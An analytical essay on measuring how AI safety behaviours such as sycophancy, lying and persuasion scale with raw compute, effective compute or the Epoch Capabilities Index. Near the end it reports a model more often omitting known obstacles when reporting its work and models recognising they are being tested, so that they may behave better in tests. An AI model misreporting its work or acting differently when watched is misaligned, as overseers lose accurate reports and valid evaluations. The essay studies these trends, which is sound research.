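These exponents measure something different from the slope of a behaviour plot. Before any correction, the share of answers that agreed with the user's stated view rose from 61% in the smallest model to 96% in the largest, about 16 points for each tenfold increase in parameters. Apart from that one odd run, the largest model needed no more examples to correct its sycophancy than the models of 14 and 32 billion parameters did, although a plot of the rates would make sycophancy look like a problem that becomes serious as models grow.

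The verdicts also depend on what the burden is measured against. The threshold of 1 assumes a safety budget that grows in proportion to N. Canale notes that if the budget grows as N^β, the threshold is β. In a separate reanalysis of public data on Pythia, a family of open models, Canale estimated an exponent of 0.60 for the compute needed to make text classifiers resist attacks. If the budget is a fixed share of pretraining compute, β depends on how the family was trained. The Pythia models all saw the same 300 billion tokens, so their compute is proportional to N and β is 1. For a family trained by the Chinchilla rule, compute grows as N² and β would be 2. With the same margin of 0.1, the threshold for "scaling helps" would then be 1.9 instead of 0.9. The interval for sycophancy would lie entirely below it, so the verdict would change from "undetermined" to "scaling helps" without any new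 measurement.

Questions of cost favour raw compute. Safety training uses actual operations on chips, so a developer needs to know how many it can afford. A budget measured in effective compute would appear to grow every year even if the developer bought no more hardware, and that growth would be real only if safety training had also become more efficient.

It is less clear how far the exponents extend beyond the tested sizes. Much of the advantage of scale comes from the small end of the range. When Canale fitted only the models with at least 7 billion parameters, the exponent for false answers rose from −0.05 to 0.63. Curved fits put the local exponents for false answers and dispositions near 1 at 72 billion, with wide intervals. Larger models also start closer to the 10% target for false answers. If the aim is instead to halve each model's own error rate, the exponent is 0.57 and the verdict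 is undetermined. Both "scaling helps" verdicts did hold in a second family, Qwen3, at sizes up to 14 billion. The project cost about $360 in rented computing, so other researchers could easily repeat it on more families.

### Undisclosed compute

The advantage of a physical count is smaller when the developer keeps the count secret. In the persuasion study, every model with more compute than Llama 3.1 405B is closed, so the part of the line nearest the frontier relies on estimates. Epoch AI, which supplied most of them, has to make assumptions when a developer publishes little. It may infer the type of chip from the company and the year. It may also guess the number format, because a chip's peak speed depends on how many bits each number takes up. For GPT-4.5, Hackenburg and colleagues multiplied Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 by ten, because industry insiders suggested that GPT-4.5 used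 about ten times as much compute.

Errors of this kind matter little on an axis that covers almost five OOMs, but they matter much more among the newest closed models. The third experiment compared two versions of GPT-4o with GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, and these models span only 1.1 OOMs. The estimates for GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 differ by a factor of 2.2, so if the lower estimate is 1.5 times too low and the higher one 1.5 times too high, the two models used about the same compute. Such errors could partly explain the low slope for developers' own models, but they can't explain the gap between two versions of the same model.

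The figures cover only pretraining, so the axis omits whatever compute OpenAI used to turn the older GPT-4o into the newer one. It also omits the extra compute used to write 12 candidate replies per turn.

Switching to effective compute solves none of this, because its first ingredient is the raw figure. A capability score does avoid the problem.

### Projecting persuasion two years ahead

A sweep contains no models built with later methods, so by itself it can't predict how persuasive the next generation will be. For a forecast, the analyst needs a growth rate for compute and some assumption about efficiency. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* estimates that compute for frontier models has grown 4.8× a year, with a 90% interval of 4.1× to 5.6×. At a round 5× a year, two years bring a 25-fold increase, or 1.4 OOMs. The pooled slope then gives

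1.4 × 1.59 ≈ 2.2 points

This projection excludes any effect of efficiency gains on persuasion. If they affect it as extra compute does, gains of 3× and 10× a year add 0.95 and 2 OOMs over the two years, and the projected rise becomes 3.7 and 5.4 points respectively. The frontier models in the study started from about 10.6 points, so the three projections lead to roughly 12.8, 14.3 and 16.0 points.

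The adjusted projections need a slope estimated from models released at about the same time. Otherwise, they count the benefit of better methods twice. The slope for open models with identical post-training meets this condition fairly well. The pooled slope meets it less well, because GPT-3.5 came out more than two years before GPT-4.5. The table repeats the projection for all three slopes.

| Slope used | Raw compute only (1.4 OOMs) | With efficiency gains of 3× a year (2.35 OOMs) | With efficiency gains of 10× a year (3.4 OOMs) |
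|---|---|---|---|
| +0.32 (developers' own post-training) | +0.4 | +0.8 | +1.1 |
| +1.59 (all models) | +2.2 | +3.7 | +5.4 |
| +1.83 (identical post-training) | +2.6 | +4.3 | +6.2 |

Raising the assumed efficiency gain from zero to 10× a year multiplies the forecast by 2.4, while moving from the lowest slope to the highest multiplies it by almost 6. The growth rate of compute is a minor source of error by comparison, since Epoch AI's interval only moves the raw forecast between 1.9 and 2.4 points. For persuasion, then, how developers post-train their models is a bigger unknown than whether to adjust the axis. The two questions also overlap, because better post-training is one way models improve at a given level of pretraining compute.

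All nine figures assume that the straight line continues. In the 2024 study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that larger models' advantage shrank towards zero once they controlled for whether a message was coherent, on topic and on the assigned side. The best models already had perfect scores on that measure, which suggested that written messages could not become much more persuasive. Conversations leave more room for improvement, and the effects in the 2025 experiments were larger, but there may also be psychological limits on how far anyone can be persuaded, which would apply to gains from both more compute and better algorithms.

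## The case for a yearly efficiency multiplier, and how uncertain it is

A plot of lying against raw compute can place a newer, stronger model to the left of an older, weaker one. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 and concentrated on post-training a smaller model, according to Epoch AI's page *AI software progress*. Yet GPT-5 scores 2.65 on the capability scale of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* and GPT-4.5 scores 2.09, a gap of about a year of frontier progress.

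Plotting models by raw training compute can also put models from different years at about the same point on the horizontal axis, which hides efficiency gains between them. GPT-3 (2020) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b (2025) used about the same training compute, but gpt-oss-20b does much better on MMLU. Epoch AI converted this difference into compute using the relationship between MMLU scores and pretraining compute among OpenAI's non-reasoning models. It estimated an efficiency gain of 2× to 5× a year, which compounds to between about 30-fold and 3,000-fold over five years.

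The best argument for a yearly efficiency multiplier is that using raw compute amounts to assuming a multiplier of exactly 1×, meaning no improvement, and almost no published estimate is compatible with that. However, the estimates disagree widely about the right number.

Another pair of models shows how a measured rate can go wrong. GPT-5 performs about as well as xAI's Grok 4, used about a fifth of the compute, and came out roughly a month later. A fivefold gain every month would compound to 5^12, or about 244 million×, a year. Epoch AI cites the pair as a warning about the method because it is unclear whether the gap reflects real progress. The two companies may have differed in efficiency, and a multiplier based on dates can't correct for that. Even at 10× a year, one month adds only 0.08 orders of magnitude to GPT-5's effective compute, while the compute gap between the models is 0.7.

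### From GPT-2 to GPT-4

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) breaks down the growth in effective compute between GPT-2 and GPT-4, which came out about four years apart.

| Component | Growth | OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| Raw compute (1.9 × 10^21 to 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP) | about 10,000× | 4.0 |
| Pretraining methods, at 3× a year for four years | about 80× | 1.9 |
| Pretraining methods, after corrections | 5× to 50× | 0.7 to 1.7 |
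| Post-training, at 3× a year for 2.75 years | about 20× | 1.3 |

Only the first row comes from figures for the two models themselves. The 80× is the yearly rate that Ho and colleagues estimated, compounded over four years, so it illustrates the multiplier but isn't evidence for it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calls the 80× slightly too high for two reasons. GPT-3 seems to have involved no major algorithmic advance over GPT-2, and GPT-4 reportedly finished training by August 2022, which left less time for improvements. The post-training row relies on an informal estimate by Anthropic, which gave no reasoning for it.

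With the corrected pretraining figure, effective compute grew by about 4.7 to 5.7 orders of magnitude, 4 of which came from raw compute. A slope of 5 points per order of magnitude of raw compute between the two models would become 3.5 to 4.3 points per order of magnitude of effective compute. Adding post-training brings the total growth to around 7 orders of magnitude and lowers the slope to about 2.9 points.

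Ho and colleagues found a similar balance with a different method, Shapley values. This method calculates how much each factor lowers a model's predicted error, averaged over every order in which the factors could be added. Larger models and datasets accounted for 60% to 95% of the improvement, and better algorithms for 5% to 40%.

Compounded from 2014 to 2023, Ho and colleagues' rate implies a gain of about 22,000×. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes this gain largely to growth in scale. Ho and colleagues warn that their data contain no direct example of a gain of even 10,000×. Such an example would exist only if someone had trained a very large model with early methods, which is unlikely.

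### A scaling law with a time trend

Ho and colleagues started from the Chinchilla scaling law and replaced its parameter count, N, and its number of training tokens, D, with "effective" quantities that grow over time:

L = E + A / N_eff^α + B / D_eff^β

N_eff = N × e^(p × (Y − Y0))

D_eff = D × e^(q × (Y − Y0))

Y is the year of publication and Y0 is the reference year. A model from the reference year counts at its actual size. A later model counts as larger than it is, because better methods get more out of each parameter. The yearly growth rate of that advantage is p, and q is the corresponding rate for training data.

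The fit estimates the effect of size (α) and the effect of date (α × p). Dividing the second by the first gives p, a ratio like d/b in the behaviour regression. Since raw compute is roughly 6 × N × D, better methods alone make effective compute grow at the rate p + q. For example, if effective parameters doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12 months, effective compute would double every 8 months, because 1/24 + 1/12 = 1/8.

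Ho and colleagues collected results for more than 400 language models on three standard collections of test text, and about 231 of the models had all the necessary information. They kept at most three models from each paper so that a few papers wouldn't dominate, which removed about 50 more. They then compared around 90 versions of the formula by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its loss from the rest. Their preferred version has separate values of A and B for each test collection and omits E, the loss that no model can remove, because they couldn't estimate it reliably from the data. This version explained about 91% of the variation in the held-out results.

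In the preferred version, the compute needed for a given loss halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is a multiplier of 2.7× a year, usually rounded to 3×, with an interval of 1.8× to 6.4×. Pooling the ten best versions gives nearly the same central figure, 7.8 months, but a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months. Halving every 1.5 months is equivalent to a multiplier of 256× a year. The choice of formula therefore adds a lot of uncertainty that the preferred version's interval leaves out. Epoch AI now lists an interval of 1.5× to 64× a year for the study, calculated from updated data.

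Ho and colleagues could not reliably determine how much of the gain came from parameters and how much from data. Small changes to the fitting procedure can change which contribution appears larger, although the combined rate is more stable.

The formula also assumes steady improvement, but real progress is uneven. The transformer, the network design behind most current language models, alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 (95% interval 3.3 to 45.7), which is nearly two years of average progress. When Ho and colleagues let the rate change at the start of a chosen year, progress was clearly faster after the start of 2017, but other break years made little difference. The average rate could easily be wrong for a behaviour plot that covers only two or three years, because the whole plot may fall on one side of such a jump.

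The simpler method, tracking the compute needed to reach one level of performance, is sensitive to the level chosen. For image recognition, Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* estimates that this choice changes the result by about a factor of ten. Fitting a formula in effect averages over levels. However, *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) points out that this needs a lot of data and that the assumed scaling law is unlikely to be exactly right.

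### Falling compute at a fixed capability

Tracking a fixed level has become popular again because it can use recent benchmark scores, which also reflect post-training. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a research nonprofit concerned with AI risk, applied this method to models from 2023 to 2025, using Epoch AI's compute estimates and an index of benchmark results. For each level of the index, it selected the models that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line to the logarithm of their compute over time.

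The median slope across levels was 1.2 OOMs a year, or 16×. A weighted average, with weights chosen by judgement, was 1.76 OOMs, or about 60×. One objection is that these estimates depend on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later models could easily match them with less. But without those two models, the weighted average falls only to about 44×, and the median stays at 16×.

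The small number of models at each level is a more serious weakness. At one level the fitted rate was about 30,000× a year, which Epoch AI treats as an obvious outlier. The method also selects the model with the lowest compute estimate, so it tends to pick estimates that are too low. MIRI's overall estimate, which also draws on earlier research, is 20× a year with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* got its estimate of about 6× a year by modelling capability as

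capability = k × ln(compute) + b

where k is the gain from compute, taken from the Llama families, and b is the quality of the methods. Among models at the capability frontier, excluding distilled ones, b rose by 0.297 units a year. Dividing by the average k of 0.168 gives 1.77, and e^1.77 is about 6.

The estimate depends on which models count as the frontier. Following the models with the highest b at each date, whatever their capability, raises the central estimate to 9×. Tracking compute at fixed levels of the same capability scale, as MIRI did with its index, gives about 10×, with individual results from 2× to 400×.

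Whitfill and colleagues derived an efficiency gain of 3.5× a year (1.265 in natural logarithms) from METR's time horizon, but this figure is sensitive to the choice of period. It relies on a slope estimated from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, in which ten times the compute multiplies the time horizon by about 2.8. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites updated METR figures in which the time horizon doubled every 196 days over 2019–2025 but every 131 days since 2023. If compute grew 4.5× a year throughout and the slope stayed the same, a rough calculation gives an efficiency gain of 3.8× a year for the longer period and about 16× for the recent one. The second figure matches MIRI's median for nearly the same years. Low and high estimates may therefore differ partly because efficiency progress really accelerated, in which case a single yearly multiplier would be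 wrong for any plot that covers both periods.

### Catch-up and frontier progress

MIRI's figure describes catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model falls. Frontier progress is how much new methods improve the strongest model that developers can build with a given amount of compute. A plot of frontier models needs a multiplier for frontier progress, because it has to estimate how much compute the reference-year methods would have needed to equal today's best models. Researchers can't observe that amount directly, because nobody has trained models that strong with the reference-year methods.

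Developers who are catching up can progress faster for reasons that don't help the leader. They can train on the outputs of the model they want to match, and they already know that its level of capability is achievable. In that case, using a catch-up rate to adjust the frontier trend would flatten its slope too much. With compute growing 5× a year, a yearly efficiency multiplier of 20× leaves 35% of the raw slope, while 3× leaves 59%.

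The multiplier for catch-up could instead be too low for the frontier. If the old methods gained little from extra compute at high levels of capability, they would need an enormous amount of it to match a current frontier model.

Behaviour studies often include both the leading system of each year and small recent models that match older large ones. No single value of g is right for a plot that combines them. Fitting each group separately, with its own rate, would avoid the problem, but few studies have enough models for that.

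### The published estimates

The intervals below aren't directly comparable, because some are 80% intervals, some are 95%, and others are simply the spread between individual results.

| Source | Method | Yearly multiplier | Interval or range | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Scaling law with a time trend | 2.7× | 1.8× to 6.4× (95%) | Pretraining loss, 2012–2023 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Llama slopes and the capability frontier | 6× | 2× to 50× across families | Benchmark capability, without distilled models |
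| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Regression on compute and date | 20× | 7× to 40× (95%) | Benchmark capability |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Falling compute at fixed capability | 10× | 2× to 400× | Benchmark capability |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Time-horizon growth minus compute growth | 3.5× | 2× to 37× (95%) | Long software tasks |
| MIRI | Falling compute at fixed capability, plus judgement | 20× | 2× to 200× (80%) | Catch-up, including post-training |
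| Epoch AI | Judgement | 10× | 2× to 50× (80%) | All training, including post-training |
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | Weighted average of four estimates | 2.5× | 1.5× to 7.5× | Mostly the cost of running models |

Epoch AI's figure of 10× a year comes from an essay by Anson Ho, who also co-wrote the 2024 study. Ho says his guess might change from one day to the next. It is higher than the 2024 figure partly because it includes post-training. If pretraining methods improve 3× a year and post-training adds another 3×, as Anthropic informally estimated, the combined improvement is 9× a year.

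The essay also gives a reason to doubt that 10× has held for long. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 are almost six years apart, so 10× a year would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient, although the two designs don't look very different. At 3× a year, the gain would be about 700×. Ho suggests that such a large gain could come from better data and from methods that help more at larger scale. Alternatively, progress may have sped up recently, in which case 10× applies only to the last few years.

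The most recent figure, from October 2026, is among the lowest, but it measures something different. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* is about how many AI researchers a fixed stock of chips could run, so it gives half the weight to the falling cost of running models and splits the other half evenly between three estimates for training.

| Estimate | Weight | Rate (natural log per year) | Multiplier |
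|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of running open models at a fixed score on science questions, after hardware gains | 1/2 | 1.17 | 3.2× |
| Pretraining of language models | 1/6 | 0.99 | 2.7× |
| Gains that don't depend on scale | 1/6 | 0.09 | 1.1× |
| Image recognition | 1/6 | 0.92 | 2.5× |
| **Weighted average** | | **0.92** | **2.5×** |

The first row isn't relevant to an axis of training compute. The other three rates average 0.67, or about 1.9× a year, but this isn't a good replacement. One of the three leaves out every gain that grows with scale, another is about image recognition, and none includes the recent gains from post-training. The pooled figure is a poor reason to choose a low multiplier for a plot of current language models.

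### Scarce data and unequal developers

Every model in these analyses needs a release date, a capability score and a compute estimate, but the compute estimate is often missing for the most important models. Capability scores also have gaps, because models soon reach the top of a benchmark, which then no longer distinguishes between them. The estimates in the table are also less independent than they appear. MIRI, Whitfill and colleagues, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* all relied on Epoch AI's data, so an error in the compute figures for a few leading models would affect all three.

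Controlled comparisons would help, and *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* recommends the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Each record includes its code design, training curves and running time. But the competition covers only one small model size, and entrants can tailor their methods to the test.

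Unequal efficiency between developers is a problem even with perfect data, because Ho and colleagues' formula gives every model from the same date the same p and q. Whitfill objects that companies probably choose how much compute and data to use after seeing how well their methods work, for instance in small experiments, which can bias the fitted rate in either direction.

The Epoch AI essay calls the possible ninefold overstatement potentially devastating. Dividing Ho and colleagues' yearly rate of 0.99 by nine gives 0.11, a multiplier of about 1.1×. The slope on the effective-compute axis would then be 94% of the raw slope, so there would be little point in adjusting for algorithmic progress.

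A rate that low is hard to reconcile with direct comparisons. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* reports that nanochat, a small open-source training project, matches GPT-2 at a 600th of the training cost. If the two are six or seven years apart, the cost fell by a factor of 2.5 to 2.9 a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites a yearly improvement of about 1.3× in hardware price-performance, which leaves roughly 2× a year for better methods. If methods had improved by only 1.1× a year, the total saving, including hardware, would have been about tenfold.

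That comparison involves a very small model, and its author rejects the claims of steady exponential gains by Epoch AI and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. But its result is consistent with the low end of the gpt-oss-20b comparison, which also came out at 2× or more. Whitfill's criticism is a good reason to distrust the precision of the 2024 estimate, but a weaker reason to think the true rate is close to zero.

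Whitfill suggests two ways to avoid the bias. Researchers could run experiments that assign compute or algorithms at random, or find a case where a company's compute use changed for reasons unrelated to the quality of its methods. Both are difficult at the frontier, where a single training run is very expensive.

### From the rate to a slope

The factor c/(c + g), which converts a raw slope into an effective one, equals one minus the share of effective-compute growth that comes from better methods. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* works out this share for the time horizon from Whitfill and colleagues' estimate and compute growth of 4.5× a year:

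1.27 / (1.27 + ln 4.5) = 0.46

An effective-compute plot would therefore keep 54% of the raw slope. The table applies this fraction and several alternatives to a slope of 5 points per raw OOM. The row for the period since 2023 uses the rough calculation from METR's faster trend.

| Basis | Software share | Factor | A slope of 5 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whitfill and colleagues, low end of interval | 0.31 | 0.69 | 3.5 |
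| Ho and colleagues' pretraining rate | 0.40 | 0.60 | 3.0 |
| Whitfill and colleagues, central estimate | 0.46 | 0.54 | 2.7 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 0.52 | 0.48 | 2.4 |
| Time horizon since 2023 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 1.8 |
| Whitfill and colleagues, high end of interval | 0.71 | 0.29 | 1.5 |

The slopes vary much less than the multipliers. Raising the multiplier from 3.5× to 37× a year, more than a tenfold increase, lowers the slope only from 2.7 to 1.5, because the formula takes the multiplier's logarithm and adds it to another term. An analyst who is unsure where the multiplier falls between 3× and 10× can still say that a frontier trend of 5 points per raw OOM is probably about 2 to 3 points per effective OOM, if the behaviour follows effective compute at all.

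More exact claims require a better estimate of how fast efficiency improves. Suppose the raw slope is again 5 points per OOM, and a developer wants to show that lying rises by less than 2 points per OOM of effective compute. With compute growing 4.5× a year, this is true only if efficiency improves by more than about 9.5× a year. Epoch AI's best guess is just above that threshold, but Ho and colleagues' entire 95% interval is below it.

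## The case for a capability score in place of compute

If effective compute is only a proxy for a model's capability, analysts could measure capability directly with benchmarks and plot lie rates against the scores. They would then not need a yearly multiplier for algorithmic progress, or an estimate of training compute for models whose developers keep it secret.

A direct measure also captures gains that an adjustment by date misses. DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1 by further post-training the pretrained model behind DeepSeek-V3, and released it 25 days after V3. The two have the same pretraining compute, and a multiplier of 10× a year would put them only 0.07 OOMs apart in effective compute. Epoch AI scores V3 at 133.1 and R1 at 139.7 on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a 6.6-point gain that took the frontier about a year before reasoning models arrived.

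### How the index works

A plain average of test scores would mislead, because developers test their models on different benchmarks and some benchmarks are much harder than others. The ECI estimates the capability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together, from one table of results. The approach comes from item response theory, which, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives the basic formula:

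expected score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 2.37 and an α of 4, GPT-4.5 (capability 2.09) and GPT-5 (2.65) would score about 25% and 75%. If the difficulty were 0, both would score almost 100%, and the benchmark couldn't separate them.

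The paper fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, using the values of C, D and α that brought predicted scores closest to actual ones. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared if other models' scores link their benchmarks.

The formula depends only on the gap between C and D, so its results stay the same if every capability and difficulty rises by the same amount, or if the scale is stretched and every α shrinks in proportion. The zero point and the unit are therefore arbitrary. For the public index, Epoch AI fixed them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which makes one unit on the paper's scale worth about 24 ECI points. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index uses 41 benchmarks, and a model needs results on at least four of them.

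The fit uses neither compute nor release dates, but the paper's capability scores still rose roughly linearly with both time and the logarithm of training compute. The scores also predicted the logarithm of METR's time horizon well, with an R² of 0.85.

### The trend and current scores

Epoch AI used data from September 2026 to fit one line through the 13 reasoning models that set a record for their type on release, and another through 10 non-reasoning models. The reasoning frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024, while the non-reasoning frontier advanced by 6 points a year between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5.

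Some caution about the change of pace is sensible, because *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tested its detection method on simulated data with no acceleration and got false alarms 38% of the time on average. But Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four capability measures, so the ECI isn't the only sign of acceleration.

| Model | Release | ECI |
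|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 (fixed) |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 138 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 (fixed) |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 169 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 |

The last two scores come from Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Google's best model in October, Gemini 4 Argon, was a little behind at 166 (Mantell and Stewart 2026, also in *The Epoch Brief*). Fable 5.2 is about six points above the reasoning trend, at the top of the trend's 90% prediction interval.

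If lying along the frontier rises by 3.5 percentage points a year and the ECI rises by 14 points a year, the behaviour slope on this axis is 0.25 percentage points of lying per ECI point. Two more years at that pace would add 28 ECI points and 7 percentage points of lying, which is the same forecast as on the raw axis.

Capability growth sped up in late 2024, which could help show whether a behaviour follows compute or capability. Frontier training compute grew about 5× a year both before and after the change. A behaviour that follows raw compute, or effective compute with a constant multiplier, should therefore have kept changing at the same yearly rate, while the rate for one that follows capability should have more than doubled. A break at that date wouldn't be conclusive, though, since training models to reason may alter their behaviour directly.

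Random error is also less of a problem for the capability score than for the compute axes. The 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, which implies a standard deviation of about 2 points. If the models' true scores have a standard deviation of 10, errors of that size would flatten a fitted slope by only about 4%, compared with about a quarter in the earlier example of unequal efficiency between developers. But these intervals don't account for developers training their models to do well on the benchmarks.

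### Safety scores that track ability

Researchers were plotting safety scores against a general capability score before the ECI existed. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks and extracted the first principal component, the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation between models. It accounted for 70.8% of the variation, and for 78.3% in a separate set of models without chat training.

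They then calculated the rank correlation between the models' scores on each safety benchmark and this capability score. They did the same with raw training compute for the 21 models where they had an estimate. They arranged every benchmark so that a higher score meant a safer model.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability | Correlation with compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising AI | +0.89 | +0.92 |
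| ETHICS | Recognising moral considerations | +0.82 | +0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | +0.81 | +0.83 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | +0.79 | +0.80 |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of groups in decisions | +0.33 | +0.34 |
| GCG | Resisting automated jailbreaks | −0.28 | −0.09 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful and power-seeking choices in games | −0.50 | −0.32 |
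| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 | −0.91 |

In most rows the two correlations are nearly equal, so for these models it made little difference whether the horizontal axis was capability or raw compute. It may matter more in a plot covering several years, because efficiency gains have had time to weaken the link between compute and capability. The models are also old. Llama 3 70B, one of the strongest in the sample, has an ECI of about 123, roughly 50 points below Claude Fable 5.2.

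The correlations matter because a plot of a "safety" score against ability will slope upwards almost automatically if the safety test mostly measures ability. For comparison, Ren and colleagues cite a correlation of about 0.82 between maths scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams meant to measure the same thing. GPQA, a set of hard science questions, is an extreme case of the overlap between safety and ability tests. Researchers use it to study how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do, but a version of it is also among Epoch AI's capability benchmarks, so a plot of GPQA against the ECI would have some of the same results on both axes.

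The choice of formula can create a trend in measured calibration, which is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, is the sum of a calibration error and a second term that shrinks as answers become more accurate, so the score can improve even if calibration does not. Across chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, compared with 0.20 for a measure based on calibration error alone.

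A downward trend can also result from greater ability. The WMDP result mostly means that models with more general knowledge also know more about biology. The sycophancy result is better evidence about behaviour, because repeating the user's opinion takes little skill. Ren and colleagues suggest that if a safety property really does improve with ability, researchers should work on problems that better models won't solve. They don't treat a high correlation with ability as proof that the property is unimportant.

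The computer scientist Boaz Barak also described a trend in terms of capability when he wrote on Windows on Theory in March 2026 that models become more aligned as they become more capable. He said this holds on multiple measures, including how well models follow their developers' written specifications for their behaviour. The post gives no figures, so we can't tell how much these measures depend on capability. Following a long specification takes skill, and a more capable model would probably do it better even if its developer had made no progress on alignment. Barak added that the improvement isn't keeping up with the rising stakes and that dishonesty remains unsolved.

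Releases in November 2026 only partly fit the claim. Anthropic said that Fable 5.2 matched or beat its recent models on most alignment measures, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more often left out known obstacles when reporting on its work. The newer model also showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than elsewhere. If more capable models are better at recognising tests, alignment scores could rise with capability even if behaviour outside tests stayed the same.

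### Objections to a capability axis

ECI points have no natural unit, and Epoch AI itself calls their absolute values meaningless. Shifting or stretching the scale wouldn't affect a forecast, but a nonlinear change could. The logistic formula determines how many points a gain on a hard benchmark is worth compared with a gain on an easy one, and another formula might turn a straight trend in lying into a curve. Rank correlations would stay the same. Analysts can also convert points into the more familiar time horizon, which doubled roughly every 5 points when the index launched. Raw compute has a physical unit, but effective compute includes operations that nobody carried out.

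A more practical problem is that the score depends on the choice of benchmarks. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put GPT-6 Astra two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 on the general index, 166 to 164, but three points behind it on software engineering. The testing company Artificial Analysis changed the benchmarks in a similar index twice within about a week of Astra's release. TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı* reported that Fable 5.1 led Astra by 66 to 61 before the changes and by 57 to 55 after the first, and that the two models tied at 53 after the second.

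Differences of two or three ECI points, or two or three months of progress at the current pace, are small on a plot that spans the 48 points from GPT-4 to Fable 5.2. But they could easily reorder a plot of only the latest models, and an analyst studying lying by coding agents would probably do better with the software engineering score.

Developers can also raise a benchmark score without making the model much better at other things. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes a possible case. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, a public set of puzzle games, against a previous record of 7.8%. On a private set of similar games, it only tied with Fable 5 and Kimi K3. Scores also depend on the test set-up. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with special supporting software and 62.7%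 with the standard version.

Combining many benchmarks limits how much any one of them can distort the score, and Epoch AI runs some tests itself so that it doesn't have to rely on developers' own reports. It still sees some evidence that developers of open models optimise for benchmarks more aggressively, which would make those models' capability scores too high. If those models also lied more or less than closed models, the error would bias the slope of the fitted line. Optimising for benchmarks doesn't affect raw compute, which is a good reason to show it alongside the index.

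There is also no agreed score at which a model becomes superhuman. The ECI has no maximum, and people don't fit neatly on it. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* notes that most people do almost perfectly on abstract visual puzzles and close to chance on expert science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. A single number can't represent both patterns, so the paper uses four.

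The top of the scale is also the hardest part to measure. *A benchmark is a sensor* uses a simplified model of the index to estimate that a score of 50% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, fixes a model's ECI to within about 0.75 points. At a score of 95%, the uncertainty is about 4 points. Writing harder benchmarks would reduce this uncertainty. Neither compute axis marks a superhuman level either, so this difficulty is no reason to prefer them.

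### Converting the index into effective compute

A capability score can be turned back into effective compute if we know how many points an extra order of magnitude of compute was worth with the methods of a reference year. Call that number s. For a reference model with raw compute C₀ and index score ECI₀,

log10(effective compute) = log10(C₀) + (ECI − ECI₀) / s

Comparing models of different sizes within a family is the natural way to estimate s, the score gain per tenfold increase in compute, but the result varies by family. The estimates below are original calculations from Epoch AI's scores. Llama 2 70B used about ten times as much compute as Llama 2 7B and scored 15 points higher, so s is about 15. Llama 3.1 405B used about 50 times as much as Llama 3.1 8B and scored 13.6 points higher, so s is about 8.

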